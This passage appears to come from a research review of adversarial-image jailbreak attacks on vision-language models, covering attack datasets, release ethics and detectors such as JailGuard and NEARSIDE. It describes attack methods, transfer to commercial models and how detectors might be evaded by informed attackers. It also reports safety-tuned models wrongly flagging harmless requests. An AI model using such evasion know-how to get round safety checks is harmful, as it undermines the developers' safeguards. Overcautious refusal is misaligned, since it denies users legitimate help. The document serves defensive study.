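The column does not follow a single rule, as RADAR and the Shayegani study show. Shayegani and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they planned to release their harmful targets and prompts, but their study is marked "no". Huang and colleagues wrote that RADAR "will be released to the public" and marked their own study "yes". However, Huang and colleagues also link to a repository for their code, while the conference version of the Shayegani paper gives no address for the data. The footnote also doesn't clearly cover the adversarial images, only the targets used to make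 them.

Huang and colleagues made RADAR's images with public code from Qi and colleagues, using that team's list of insults as targets. Zhang and colleagues write that their code and dataset are on a website. The "yes" for Tu and colleagues doesn't show what they released.

The "no" for Carlini and colleagues is fair because they did not publish their selection of phrases. Another group could build a similar test from the same public datasets but could not recreate the original.

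Adversarial images transfer poorly between models, so reproducing a result from 2023 also requires the exact version of LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 that the researchers attacked.

### Who checked the responses?

Only RADAR is marked "yes" for data filtering, but the March 2025 version of the JailGuard paper also describes filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested all their image attacks on MiniGPT-4 and kept those that worked. They followed a published method in which a judge scores each response from 1 to 5.

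They filtered their text jailbreaks even more strictly. They kept only prompts whose responses received the top score, then two of them read the prompts and responses to confirm that each attack had succeeded. Each reader spent about ten days on this, and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.97). Huang and colleagues wrote their comparison in 2024, so their "no" may have been correct for the version they had seen.

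For RADAR, Huang and colleagues checked that the model responded harmlessly to the same request with the unaltered photograph. JailGuard's filter does not include this check. JailGuard's 600 harmless inputs come from the training data of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, so their photographs and questions differ from those in the attacks. A detector could score well on them by recognising dangerous subjects, without detecting any changes to the pixels.

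The other five studies aimed to measure how often an attack works, so they had to keep the failures. A "no" for filtering is therefore not a fault in these studies. Carlini and colleagues had no failures to discard.

This version of the table separates the things that the original combines:

| Study | Adversarial images | Optimised towards | Tested mainly with | Released | Kept only confirmed cases |
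|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | At most 200 | Toxic sentences, apparently | Harmful queries | Code and data | Yes, for attacks |
| Tu and colleagues | From 3 models, plus many for wrong descriptions | Toxic sentences; unrelated words | Toxicity prompts; requests for descriptions | Yes, according to Huang and colleagues | No |
| Carlini and colleagues | Not reported | Toxic phrases | Ordinary chat messages | No repository named | No |
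| Qi and colleagues | 12 | 66 toxic sentences | 40 harmful queries; 1,225 sentence beginnings | Code and sentences | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Not reported | Fixed words, mostly harmless | Ordinary questions about photographs | Code and prompts | No |
| Shayegani and colleagues | At least 64 | Embeddings of harmful words and pictures | Harmful queries | Targets and prompts promised | No |
| RADAR | Up to 4,000 | Harmful answers; 66 insults | Harmful queries; the insults | Code; data promised | Yes, for both images |

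The seven studies in the table are also less independent than they appear. Tu and colleagues copied the settings of the Qi study, Zhang and colleagues apparently used its method, and Huang and colleagues used its code. A defence that works on all of their images may therefore have been tested against little more than one method of making them.

### JailBreakV: 28,000 pairs without optimised images

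Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *JailBreakV*, a set of 28,000 text-image pairs, to test whether text that jailbreaks a language model also works on a VLM. (They are a different group from the Luo and colleagues in the tables above.) The set has seven times as many samples as RADAR, and none of its images has optimised pixels.

They began with 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 kinds of prohibited content and used several existing text attacks, including GCG, to turn them into 89,940 jailbreak prompts. They tried the prompts on eight language models and kept the 5,000 (about 6%) that succeeded on the most models. They paired each of these with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture related to the request, which gave 20,000 pairs. The other 8,000 pairs have harmful words written into the image, a generated picture of the subject, or both.

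The four kinds of image made little difference to the text attacks. Averaged over ten VLMs, the success rate was 54.3% with photographs, 56.8% with noise, 57.3% with blank images and 57.6% with generated pictures. For most purposes, then, the 20,000 pairs amount to 5,000 text attacks tested four times. (Luo and colleagues put the average for all text attacks at 50.5%, but their detailed results give 56.5%, which also fits the 44% they report for the whole collection.)

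The 8,000 image attacks succeeded only about 13% of the time, and Luo and colleagues conclude that text attacks are more effective than image attacks. The comparison is unfair because they selected the strongest 6% of the text prompts and describe no similar selection for the images. They also used the same classifier, Llama Guard, to choose the prompts and to score the final results. Some prompts may have been kept because Llama Guard tended to misclassify their responses as harmful, and the same errors would raise the final score. The collection also contains no optimised images, so the result does not apply to attacks like those of Carlini and colleagues or Qi and colleagues.

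This selection is a weaker kind of filtering than RADAR's. It confirms that a prompt worked on language models, but it doesn't check whether the finished pair works on a VLM or how a model answers the plain request.

### PHANTOM: 47,524 ready-made attacks

Gallivanone and colleagues released PHANTOM in June 2026 with 47,524 attack samples, nearly 12 times as many as RADAR. The samples cover 55 subcategories of harm, which the researchers group into ten categories, such as cybersecurity and privacy. They made the attacks on six recent open VLMs with five existing methods:

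| Method | Samples | Share | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 13,283 | 28.0% | Harmful text in the image |
| BAP | 13,070 | 27.5% | Image and text altered together |
| CSDJ | 11,015 | 23.2% | Harmful text in the image |
| FC Attack | 8,267 | 17.4% | Harmful text in a flowchart |
| IDEATOR | 1,889 | 4.0% | Conversation over several turns |

Only BAP (Bi-modal Adversarial Prompt) optimises pixels as the earliest work in this literature did, so at most 27.5% of PHANTOM consists of such images. The number of different optimised images may be much smaller than 13,070, because BAP is designed to make one image work with many requests. More than two thirds of the samples rely on text that a model can read.

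Most of PHANTOM's requests come from older collections. Gallivanone and colleagues took 1,953 from JailBreakV and 5,363 from three others, then added 747 about child safety that they wrote with help from GPT-5.4. Removing near-duplicates left 7,826 of these 8,063 requests, and PHANTOM averages about six attacks for each. The sizes of the public collections can't be added together, because the same requests appear in several of them.

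It is less clear how Gallivanone and colleagues filtered the attacks. They write that a classifier had to decide whether each generated sample was a successful attack, but they do not explain in their description of the dataset what they did with the failures. The number of FC Attack samples per model ranges only from 1,249 to 1,492, as one would expect if they had made the same number of attempts on each model and then removed some failures. The variation could also have other causes, such as errors while generating the samples.

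Gallivanone and colleagues later tested a fixed selection of 1,100 attacks per method. On six commercial models from earlier in 2026, the average success rate ranged from 8% to 49% for BAP and from 66% to 83% for CSDJ. The classifier from the generation stage again served as the judge, and they caution against reading its results as absolute measures of harm.

Gallivanone and colleagues take the results as clear evidence that attacks transfer from open to commercial models. This is plausible for attacks that put text in the image, because written words have the same meaning for every model that can read them. The results are weaker evidence that optimised pixels transfer, which the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to show. BAP changes the text as well as the image, and Gallivanone and colleagues describe no test that pairs the BAP text with an ordinary picture, so the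 text alone might account for most of BAP's success.

### Which other collections contain optimised images?

Gallivanone and colleagues also describe several other collections. The table places them beside JailBreakV and PHANTOM.

| Collection | Samples | Optimised images | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (2024) | 5,040 | None | Written words and generated pictures |
| JailBreakV (2024) | 28,000 | None | Text jailbreaks, written words and generated pictures |
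| B-AVIBench (2024) | About 316,000 | Some, found by repeated queries | Altered text and tests of biased content |
| MMJ-Bench (2025) | 1,000 | Some, from several methods | Written words and other image attacks |
| SafeBench (2026) | 9,200 | Possibly some, through BAP | Text attacks, audio and plain harmful requests |
| PHANTOM (2026) | 47,524 | At most 13,070 | Mostly written words |

MMJ-Bench is the closest of these to the 2023 studies. Its attacks labelled ADV-16, ADV-64 and ADV-inf match three of the four limits in the Qi study. It has only 1,000 samples, but its variety of methods could make it better than a larger set for testing whether a defence works on more than one kind of attack.

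B-AVIBench has by far the most samples, but they include ten kinds of text attack and nine kinds of biased content as well as four kinds of image attack. Only 2,300 of SafeBench's samples, a quarter of the total, are text-image pairs. SafeBench also shares its name with an older set of 500 harmful requests, so a result "on SafeBench" could refer to either.

RADAR is unusual among these collections because it pairs every adversarial image with the photograph it was made from. That pairing is more useful than a larger number of samples for studying how optimised pixels affect a model.

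### Should researchers release attack data?

Gallivanone and colleagues say they released PHANTOM mainly because making thousands of attacks takes computing power that small research groups often lack. Many benchmarks provide tools for generating attacks, but few include large numbers of finished samples. A shared set also lets researchers test different models on the same attacks, which makes their results easier to compare and reproduce.

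Other studies emphasise defence. Huang and colleagues argue that small datasets with few kinds of harm had prevented thorough tests of defences. Zhang and colleagues released their data to promote security research, and note that collected attacks can help developers understand how attackers work.

The history of this field supports the case for openness. RADAR and the later comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues would have been harder to produce without the code and sentences from Qi and colleagues. By contrast, nobody can check the perfect scores in the Carlini study because details are missing.

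The main argument against releasing the data is that it can also help attackers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that JailBreakV's prompts could make VLMs produce malicious output, because they selected the prompts for their high success rates. They expect no immediate harm from the research, but they require people to ask permission before using the dataset. This gives them some control over who has it but slows down legitimate users.

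Gallivanone and colleagues likewise call PHANTOM a "dual-use resource". As precautions, they provide content warnings, category labels and structured descriptions of the samples, and they say institutions should have safeguards for sensitive material, including the child safety category. These measures help careful researchers handle the data but do not stop anyone from misusing it. Gallivanone and colleagues also suggest using PHANTOM to fine-tune models that generate attacks, which could help test defences but could equally give people new attacks to misuse.

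Shayegani and colleagues were more selective about what they showed, withholding one target picture because of its disturbing content, but they described the attack in full and printed many of the instructions. They called for better defences and argued that developers need to align the whole model, not only its text input.

How much a release helps an attacker depends on the kind of attack. An image optimised for MiniGPT-4 is of little use against current commercial models, because such images rarely transfer. It also adds little for someone who has MiniGPT-4's weights, because they can make new images with public code and the model answers many harmful requests without any attack. For RADAR and the studies of 2023, the benefits of release therefore seem to outweigh the risks.

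Open release is harder to justify for PHANTOM, because many of its samples worked on commercial models that were only months old. That makes them valuable both to developers looking for weaknesses and to attackers. Gallivanone and colleagues want to spare small research groups the cost of these methods, but that cost also deters some people from misusing them, and an open download removes it for both groups. As long as the attacks still work on models in use, requiring permission, as Luo and colleagues did for JailBreakV, would preserve most of the benefit.

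## Can adversarial images be detected or cleaned?

Defences can clean or detect many of the adversarial images described so far, but researchers have tested them almost entirely against attackers who did not expect them. Qi and colleagues cleaned their own adversarial images with DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it. JailGuard, by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether small changes to an input produce very different responses. NEARSIDE, by Huang and colleagues, measures a shift in the model's internal vectors. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 score higher than JailGuard on the same kind of attack, though some may be detecting harmful requests rather than altered pixels.

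### Cleaning an image with noise

An adversarial image depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes. DiffPure buries that pattern in random noise, then restores the picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The noisy picture is

x_t = √α·x₀ + √(1 − α)·η

Here x₀ is the original picture, η is random noise, and √(1 − α) is the noise level. At a level of 0.5, the picture keeps about 87% of its original strength, and at 0.75 it keeps about 66%. Ideally, the restored picture shows the same scene without the attacker's pattern. The method requires no knowledge of the attack or the VLM, so a developer can put it in front of any model.

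Qi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 for the restoration and repeated their toxic-continuation test on MiniGPT-4. The table shows the share of continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic. With the ordinary panda, the share was 34.8%.

| Adversarial image | Not cleaned | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
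| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

For the image with no perturbation limit, every noise level brought toxicity slightly below the baseline. But at two of the three levels, the image with the smallest perturbation (16/255) still produced 13 to 15 percentage points more toxic text than the ordinary panda. Only the middle level brought all four images to within 3 points of the baseline. Qi and colleagues conclude that all three levels work and that the results match the ordinary image, which overstates the results for the 16/255 image.

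Heavy noise should bury a small pattern more easily than a large one, so its poor performance on the 16/255 image is odd. At the 0.75 level, attacks on identity groups fell from 8.4% to 3.5%, close to the ordinary panda's 2.7%, but profanity stayed at 34.5%, far above the panda's 25.1%. The hostility that the image was optimised for had mostly gone, and the remaining toxicity may have come from whatever the restored picture showed. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary panda put through the same process, which would have been a useful control. With only one image per budget, chance could also explain part of the result.

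The test measured toxic continuations, so it does not show how often a cleaned image would still make the model answer a harmful query.

### Comparing responses to altered copies

JailGuard is based on the observation that attacks are fragile. Slightly rotating or blurring an ordinary photograph usually changes a VLM's description of it very little. The same change may disable an adversarial image, so the VLM responds to some altered copies with harmful text and to others with a refusal or a plain description.

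Zhang and colleagues make eight altered copies of each input. For images, they choose at random between rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours. They collect the model's response to each copy and turn it into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. Then they compute the cosine similarity S_ij between every two responses and rescale each row of similarities so that it adds up to 1:

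Q_i(k) = S_ik / Σₖ S_ik

Q_i describes how response i relates to all the others. Two responses with similar meanings have similar rows. The difference between two rows is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D_ij = Σₖ Q_i(k)·log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k))

JailGuard flags the input as an attack if any D_ij reaches 0.025. It also flags the input if every response contains a refusal phrase, because a set of identical refusals would otherwise look harmless.

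Suppose two of three responses are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both. Dividing each row of similarities by its sum turns the first row, (1, 1, 0.5), into (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the third, (0.5, 0.5, 1), into (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). With natural logarithms, the divergence between these two rows is about 0.19, well over the threshold. If the similarities between all three responses were between 0.9 and 0.95, the divergence would be around 0.004.

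Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on their own 1,000 image inputs, of which 400 were attacks, and report 82.90% accuracy and 88.25% recall. The best earlier method they tested reached 70.70% accuracy. JailGuard's precision was 74.00%, which implies that it flagged about 124 of the 600 harmless inputs, or one in five. The reported results cover the whole dataset, including the 70% used to choose the threshold and the mix of alterations, so accuracy on new inputs is probably somewhat lower.

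False alarms are hard to avoid with this approach because some harmless requests have many good answers. A model asked to suggest names for a group chat may give a completely different list each time. Making more copies catches more attacks but also makes it more likely that two harmless responses will differ. In a smaller test, recall on images rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32, while accuracy for most kinds of alteration peaked between 6 and 14 copies.

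### A direction in the model's hidden states

NEARSIDE does not wait for a response. While a VLM reads its input, each layer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. Huang and colleagues take the last layer's hidden state for the last token of the input, which they call E. They compute it for the adversarial and the ordinary input in each of a model's 500 training pairs from RADAR. The average difference is what they call the attacking direction:

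D = (1/n)·Σᵢ (E_adv,i − E_ord,i)

The idea comes from research on steering vectors, which found that adding such an average difference to a language model's hidden states can make its output more truthful, for example. Huang and colleagues use the vector to measure instead of to steer. They project each new input onto the direction and flag it as adversarial if

E·D/‖D‖ > t

The threshold t is the average projection of all the training inputs, ordinary and adversarial. Because the two groups are equal in size, t lies halfway between their mean projections.

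Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose there are two training pairs:

| Training input | Hidden state | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A, ordinary | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Pair A, adversarial | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Pair B, ordinary | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Pair B, adversarial | (7, 5) | 8.2 |

The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), so their average, D, is (3, 4). Dividing D by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The projection of (3, 5) is 0.6·3 + 0.8·5 = 5.8. The four projections average 4.5, which becomes the threshold. A new input at (4, 4) projects to 5.6, so NEARSIDE flags it. NEARSIDE measures only how far an input lies along D, so an input at (6, 0), which projects to 3.6, passes even though it may be further from the ordinary training inputs than some adversarial inputs are.

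### NEARSIDE and JailGuard on the same data

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on RADAR's three test sets for each model. Every set has equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary inputs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model and source of harmful text | NEARSIDE accuracy | NEARSIDE recall | JailGuard accuracy | JailGuard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, HH-RLHF | 84.4% | 78.2% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
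| LLaVA, insults | 94.0% | 88.4% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA, Harm-Data | 71.0% | 43.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| MiniGPT-4, HH-RLHF | 99.4% | 99.6% | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, insults | 81.1% | 63.2% | 56.6% | 81.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, Harm-Data | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.8% | 61.2% |

NEARSIDE's average accuracy is 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. JailGuard's averages are 51.8% and 54.8%, barely better than guessing.

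NEARSIDE's weakest result is its 43.0% recall on LLaVA with Harm-Data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which they set using HH-RLHF requests. In the worked example, if a different kind of request moved every hidden state by (−2, −1), all the projections would fall by 2. The adversarial input from pair A would drop to 3.8 and be classified as ordinary, although the two groups would be just as far apart as before. On the real data, a threshold of −13 would have raised recall to 87.6%, but the researchers found that threshold by looking at the test results, which a developer facing a new kind of request could not do.

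JailGuard performed near chance on RADAR, although it reached 82.90% on its own data. Much of the drop comes from false alarms. The figures imply that JailGuard flagged between 42% and 68% of RADAR's ordinary images, compared with about 21% of the harmless inputs in its own dataset. RADAR's ordinary images come with harmful requests, and the responses that passed RADAR's filter were presumably often refusals. JailGuard treats a full set of refusals as a sign of attack. If Huang and colleagues kept that rule, it probably caused false alarms on these images. The comparison is a fair test of whether JailGuard can recognise altered pixels, but it is a weaker test of whether JailGuard can protect a chatbot, because blocking a harmful request that comes with an ordinary photograph does no damage.

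But JailGuard has also done poorly in independent tests. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), the source of one of the collections in the previous section, found it the least effective of the defences compared, possibly because it relies on the model's own tendency to refuse. JailGuard also made the models less useful on regular tasks.

### Speed, smaller changes and other models

NEARSIDE took an average of 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA. In a test on 20 inputs, it was 41 to 336 times as fast as the alternatives on LLaVA, and 132 to 1,190 times as fast on MiniGPT-4. The alternatives were JailGuard and two judges that read the finished response, the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o mini. The judges' times include the time the model spends writing its response, which a chatbot would write anyway. NEARSIDE does save time over JailGuard, which needs eight extra responses. It may add almost no computation in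 practice, because the model has to compute the same hidden state before it can begin its answer.

Like DiffPure, NEARSIDE worked less well on small perturbations. Huang and colleagues built the direction from images with a budget of 32/255, then tested it on 100 adversarial images at each of three other settings, using LLaVA and the insults. Recall was 70% at 16/255, 89% at 64/255 and 98% with no limit. An attacker who can succeed with smaller changes would therefore be harder to catch.

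The researchers also tried using a direction from one model on the other. Because the two models have different embedding spaces, they compressed the hidden states and fitted a linear map between them, using 5,000 ordinary inputs. With this method, a developer doesn't need to make adversarial images for a new model. Accuracy on LLaVA fell from 83.1% to an average of 69.5% with MiniGPT-4's direction, and accuracy on MiniGPT-4 fell from 93.5% to 85.1% with LLaVA's. But the borrowed direction and threshold improved one result, raising recall on LLaVA with Harm-Data from 43.0% to 71.0%.

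When Huang and colleagues compressed the hidden states further, from 2,048 dimensions to 256, accuracy stayed above 83% for transfer from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4. From MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA, accuracy on the insults fell to 50.9% with 100% recall, which means the detector flagged nearly every input. They report that transfer stays strong after this compression, but the evidence is much better for the first direction than for the second, and it covers only two models.

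### What did NEARSIDE learn to recognise?

All these results come from one attack method and two models from 2023. RADAR's filter leaves open the possibility that a detector responds to signs of compliance rather than to altered pixels. This is a particular concern for NEARSIDE because the last hidden state before the response probably carries information about what the model will write.

Huang and colleagues could have checked this by running NEARSIDE on the pairs they discarded to see whether its classifications depended on the image or the response. Detecting compliance might still be useful, but it is a different task from detecting adversarial images.

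RADAR also has no harmless requests for measuring false alarms, apart from any mild ones that slipped into its sources. NEARSIDE flagged at most 1% of the ordinary images on five of the six test sets, and about 9% on the sixth, LLaVA with HH-RLHF. Even 1% can be too many if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches every attack, 100,000 images would produce 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten would be false. We can't tell from this experiment whether the false-alarm rate on holiday photographs and homework questions would be lower or higher than 1%.

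### Newer detectors

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested six detectors on newer VLMs, with the attack of Qi and colleagues among the six kinds of jailbreak. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below that means the detector tends to rank the harmless inputs as more suspicious. These are the results for the Qi attack:

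| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| CIDER | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| GradSafe | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Learning to Detect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

JailGuard, CIDER and MirrorCheck use only the model's inputs and outputs. Each did well on at most one or two models and performed at or below chance on another. Like DiffPure, CIDER denoises the image, and it also compares the image's meaning with that of the request. The other three detectors use the model's hidden states or gradients, as NEARSIDE does, and were generally more reliable. JailGuard was by far the slowest, at 15 to 21 seconds per input, compared with 0.25 to 0.62 seconds for Learning to Detect.

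Liang and colleagues propose Learning to Detect, a method that uses no attack examples in training. A simple classifier at each layer estimates how unsafe the input is. A second network learns to reproduce the pattern of these estimates for harmless inputs, and the method flags an input as an attack if the network reproduces its pattern poorly.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence that the detector recognizes adversarial images than they seem. The harmless test inputs were ordinary questions, while the attacks used harmful requests, so a detector could tell them apart by subject alone. There is direct evidence that this one partly did, because its layers on average rated plain harmful requests as even more unsafe than the attacked ones. That may suit a developer who wants to stop harmful queries, but the detector might miss an image that a third party has planted in a conversation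 with harmless text. RADAR's matched pairs prevent a detector from separating inputs by subject.

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested a detector that needs no access to the VLM. The detector is trained on harmless image-text pairs and on deliberately corrupted copies, made for example by swapping the question or adding a harmful phrase. It works on CLIP embeddings and combines three scores, for mismatched content, harmful concepts and suspicious formatting. On the Qi attack, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 across the four perturbation limits. The smaller version of HiddenDetect scored 0.98 on all four.

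This test was probably small. After rounding, its AUROC values are all multiples of 1/1,600, which is consistent with 40 attacks and 40 harmless inputs, and Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful requests. The gaps between the two leading detectors are too small to rank them on a test of that size.

The same experiment shows that a detector can work well on one kind of attack and less well on another. *JailDAM* (2025) introduced a detector that compares inputs with a stored list of harmful concepts, and its tests mainly covered pictures containing harmful words or scenes. Jing and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.95 for it on such attacks, but only 0.79 to 0.89 on optimised images, which don't have to show anything harmful.

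False alarms remain common. When Jing and colleagues tested the detectors on harmless requests containing alarming words, SelfGuard flagged 18% of them, the two versions of HiddenDetect flagged 45% and 54%, and JailDAM flagged 82%.

Other recent work is closer to NEARSIDE. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* bases its defence on a direction computed for each layer from just 50 jailbroken and 50 refused inputs. These groups differ in whether the model complied, so it is clear what the direction represents. *SALLIE* (2026) compares hidden states from several layers with stored examples, also in a single pass. On one small model from Google's Gemma family, changing only the threshold raised its F1 score on visual attacks from 0.68 to 0.98. As with NEARSIDE on Harm-Data, a detector can separate attacks from other inputs well and still fail because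 its threshold is in the wrong place.

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues include NEARSIDE in their experiments, so its accuracy on newer models is unknown.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing images may fail against attackers who adapt to it. Qi and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and they warn that DiffPure might also falter against an adapted attack. NEARSIDE seems especially exposed in a white-box setting because its score is a smooth function of the pixels, like the loss that the attacker already minimises. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

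Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard against an informed attacker, but only with text. They padded 200 text attacks with harmless material designed to mislead the component that picks out suspicious sentences. Detection fell from 90% to 84% with one of JailGuard's text alterations and from 84% to 82.5% with another. The test was mild because the attacker targeted only one component and did not optimise the attack against the final score. JailGuard alters images differently, so the result does not carry over to images.

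Most of the newer studies leave open whether their detectors withstand attackers who know about them. Liang and colleagues list attacks that manipulate hidden states as a limitation, and Jing and colleagues leave attacks optimised against their detector to future work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) do test such attackers in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector compares an image with a large set of general descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. However, it protects CLIP-style models, which match images with text and do not write answers, so there is no refusal for an attacker to overcome.

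Even a detector that withstood such attacks would protect only models that a developer runs as a service. Someone who downloads LLaVA can run it without the detector. Qi and colleagues make the same point about DiffPure.

### Can safety training replace a detector?

Safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain wherever the model is deployed. Adversarial training is a form of safety training that includes adversarial examples in the training data. Qi and colleagues consider it too expensive for models of this size. It also typically assumes small perturbations and a fixed list of correct labels, whereas a jailbreak image can look like static and a VLM can write any text.

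Ordinary safety fine-tuning requires fewer resources, but it can make a model overcautious. Jing and colleagues tested two LLaVA-1.5 models fine-tuned on the VLGuard dataset alongside the detectors. The models caught 98% of attacks from JailBreakV, but they also flagged about 40% of harmless requests that were unusually long, complex or formatted. SelfGuard caught 99% of the attacks and flagged 20% of those harmless requests. None of the attacks in that test used optimised pixels. The best evidence on such attacks is the Qwen2-VL experiment described earlier, in which safety fine-tuning that included the vision encoder stopped ordinary adversarial images but not a stronger attack.
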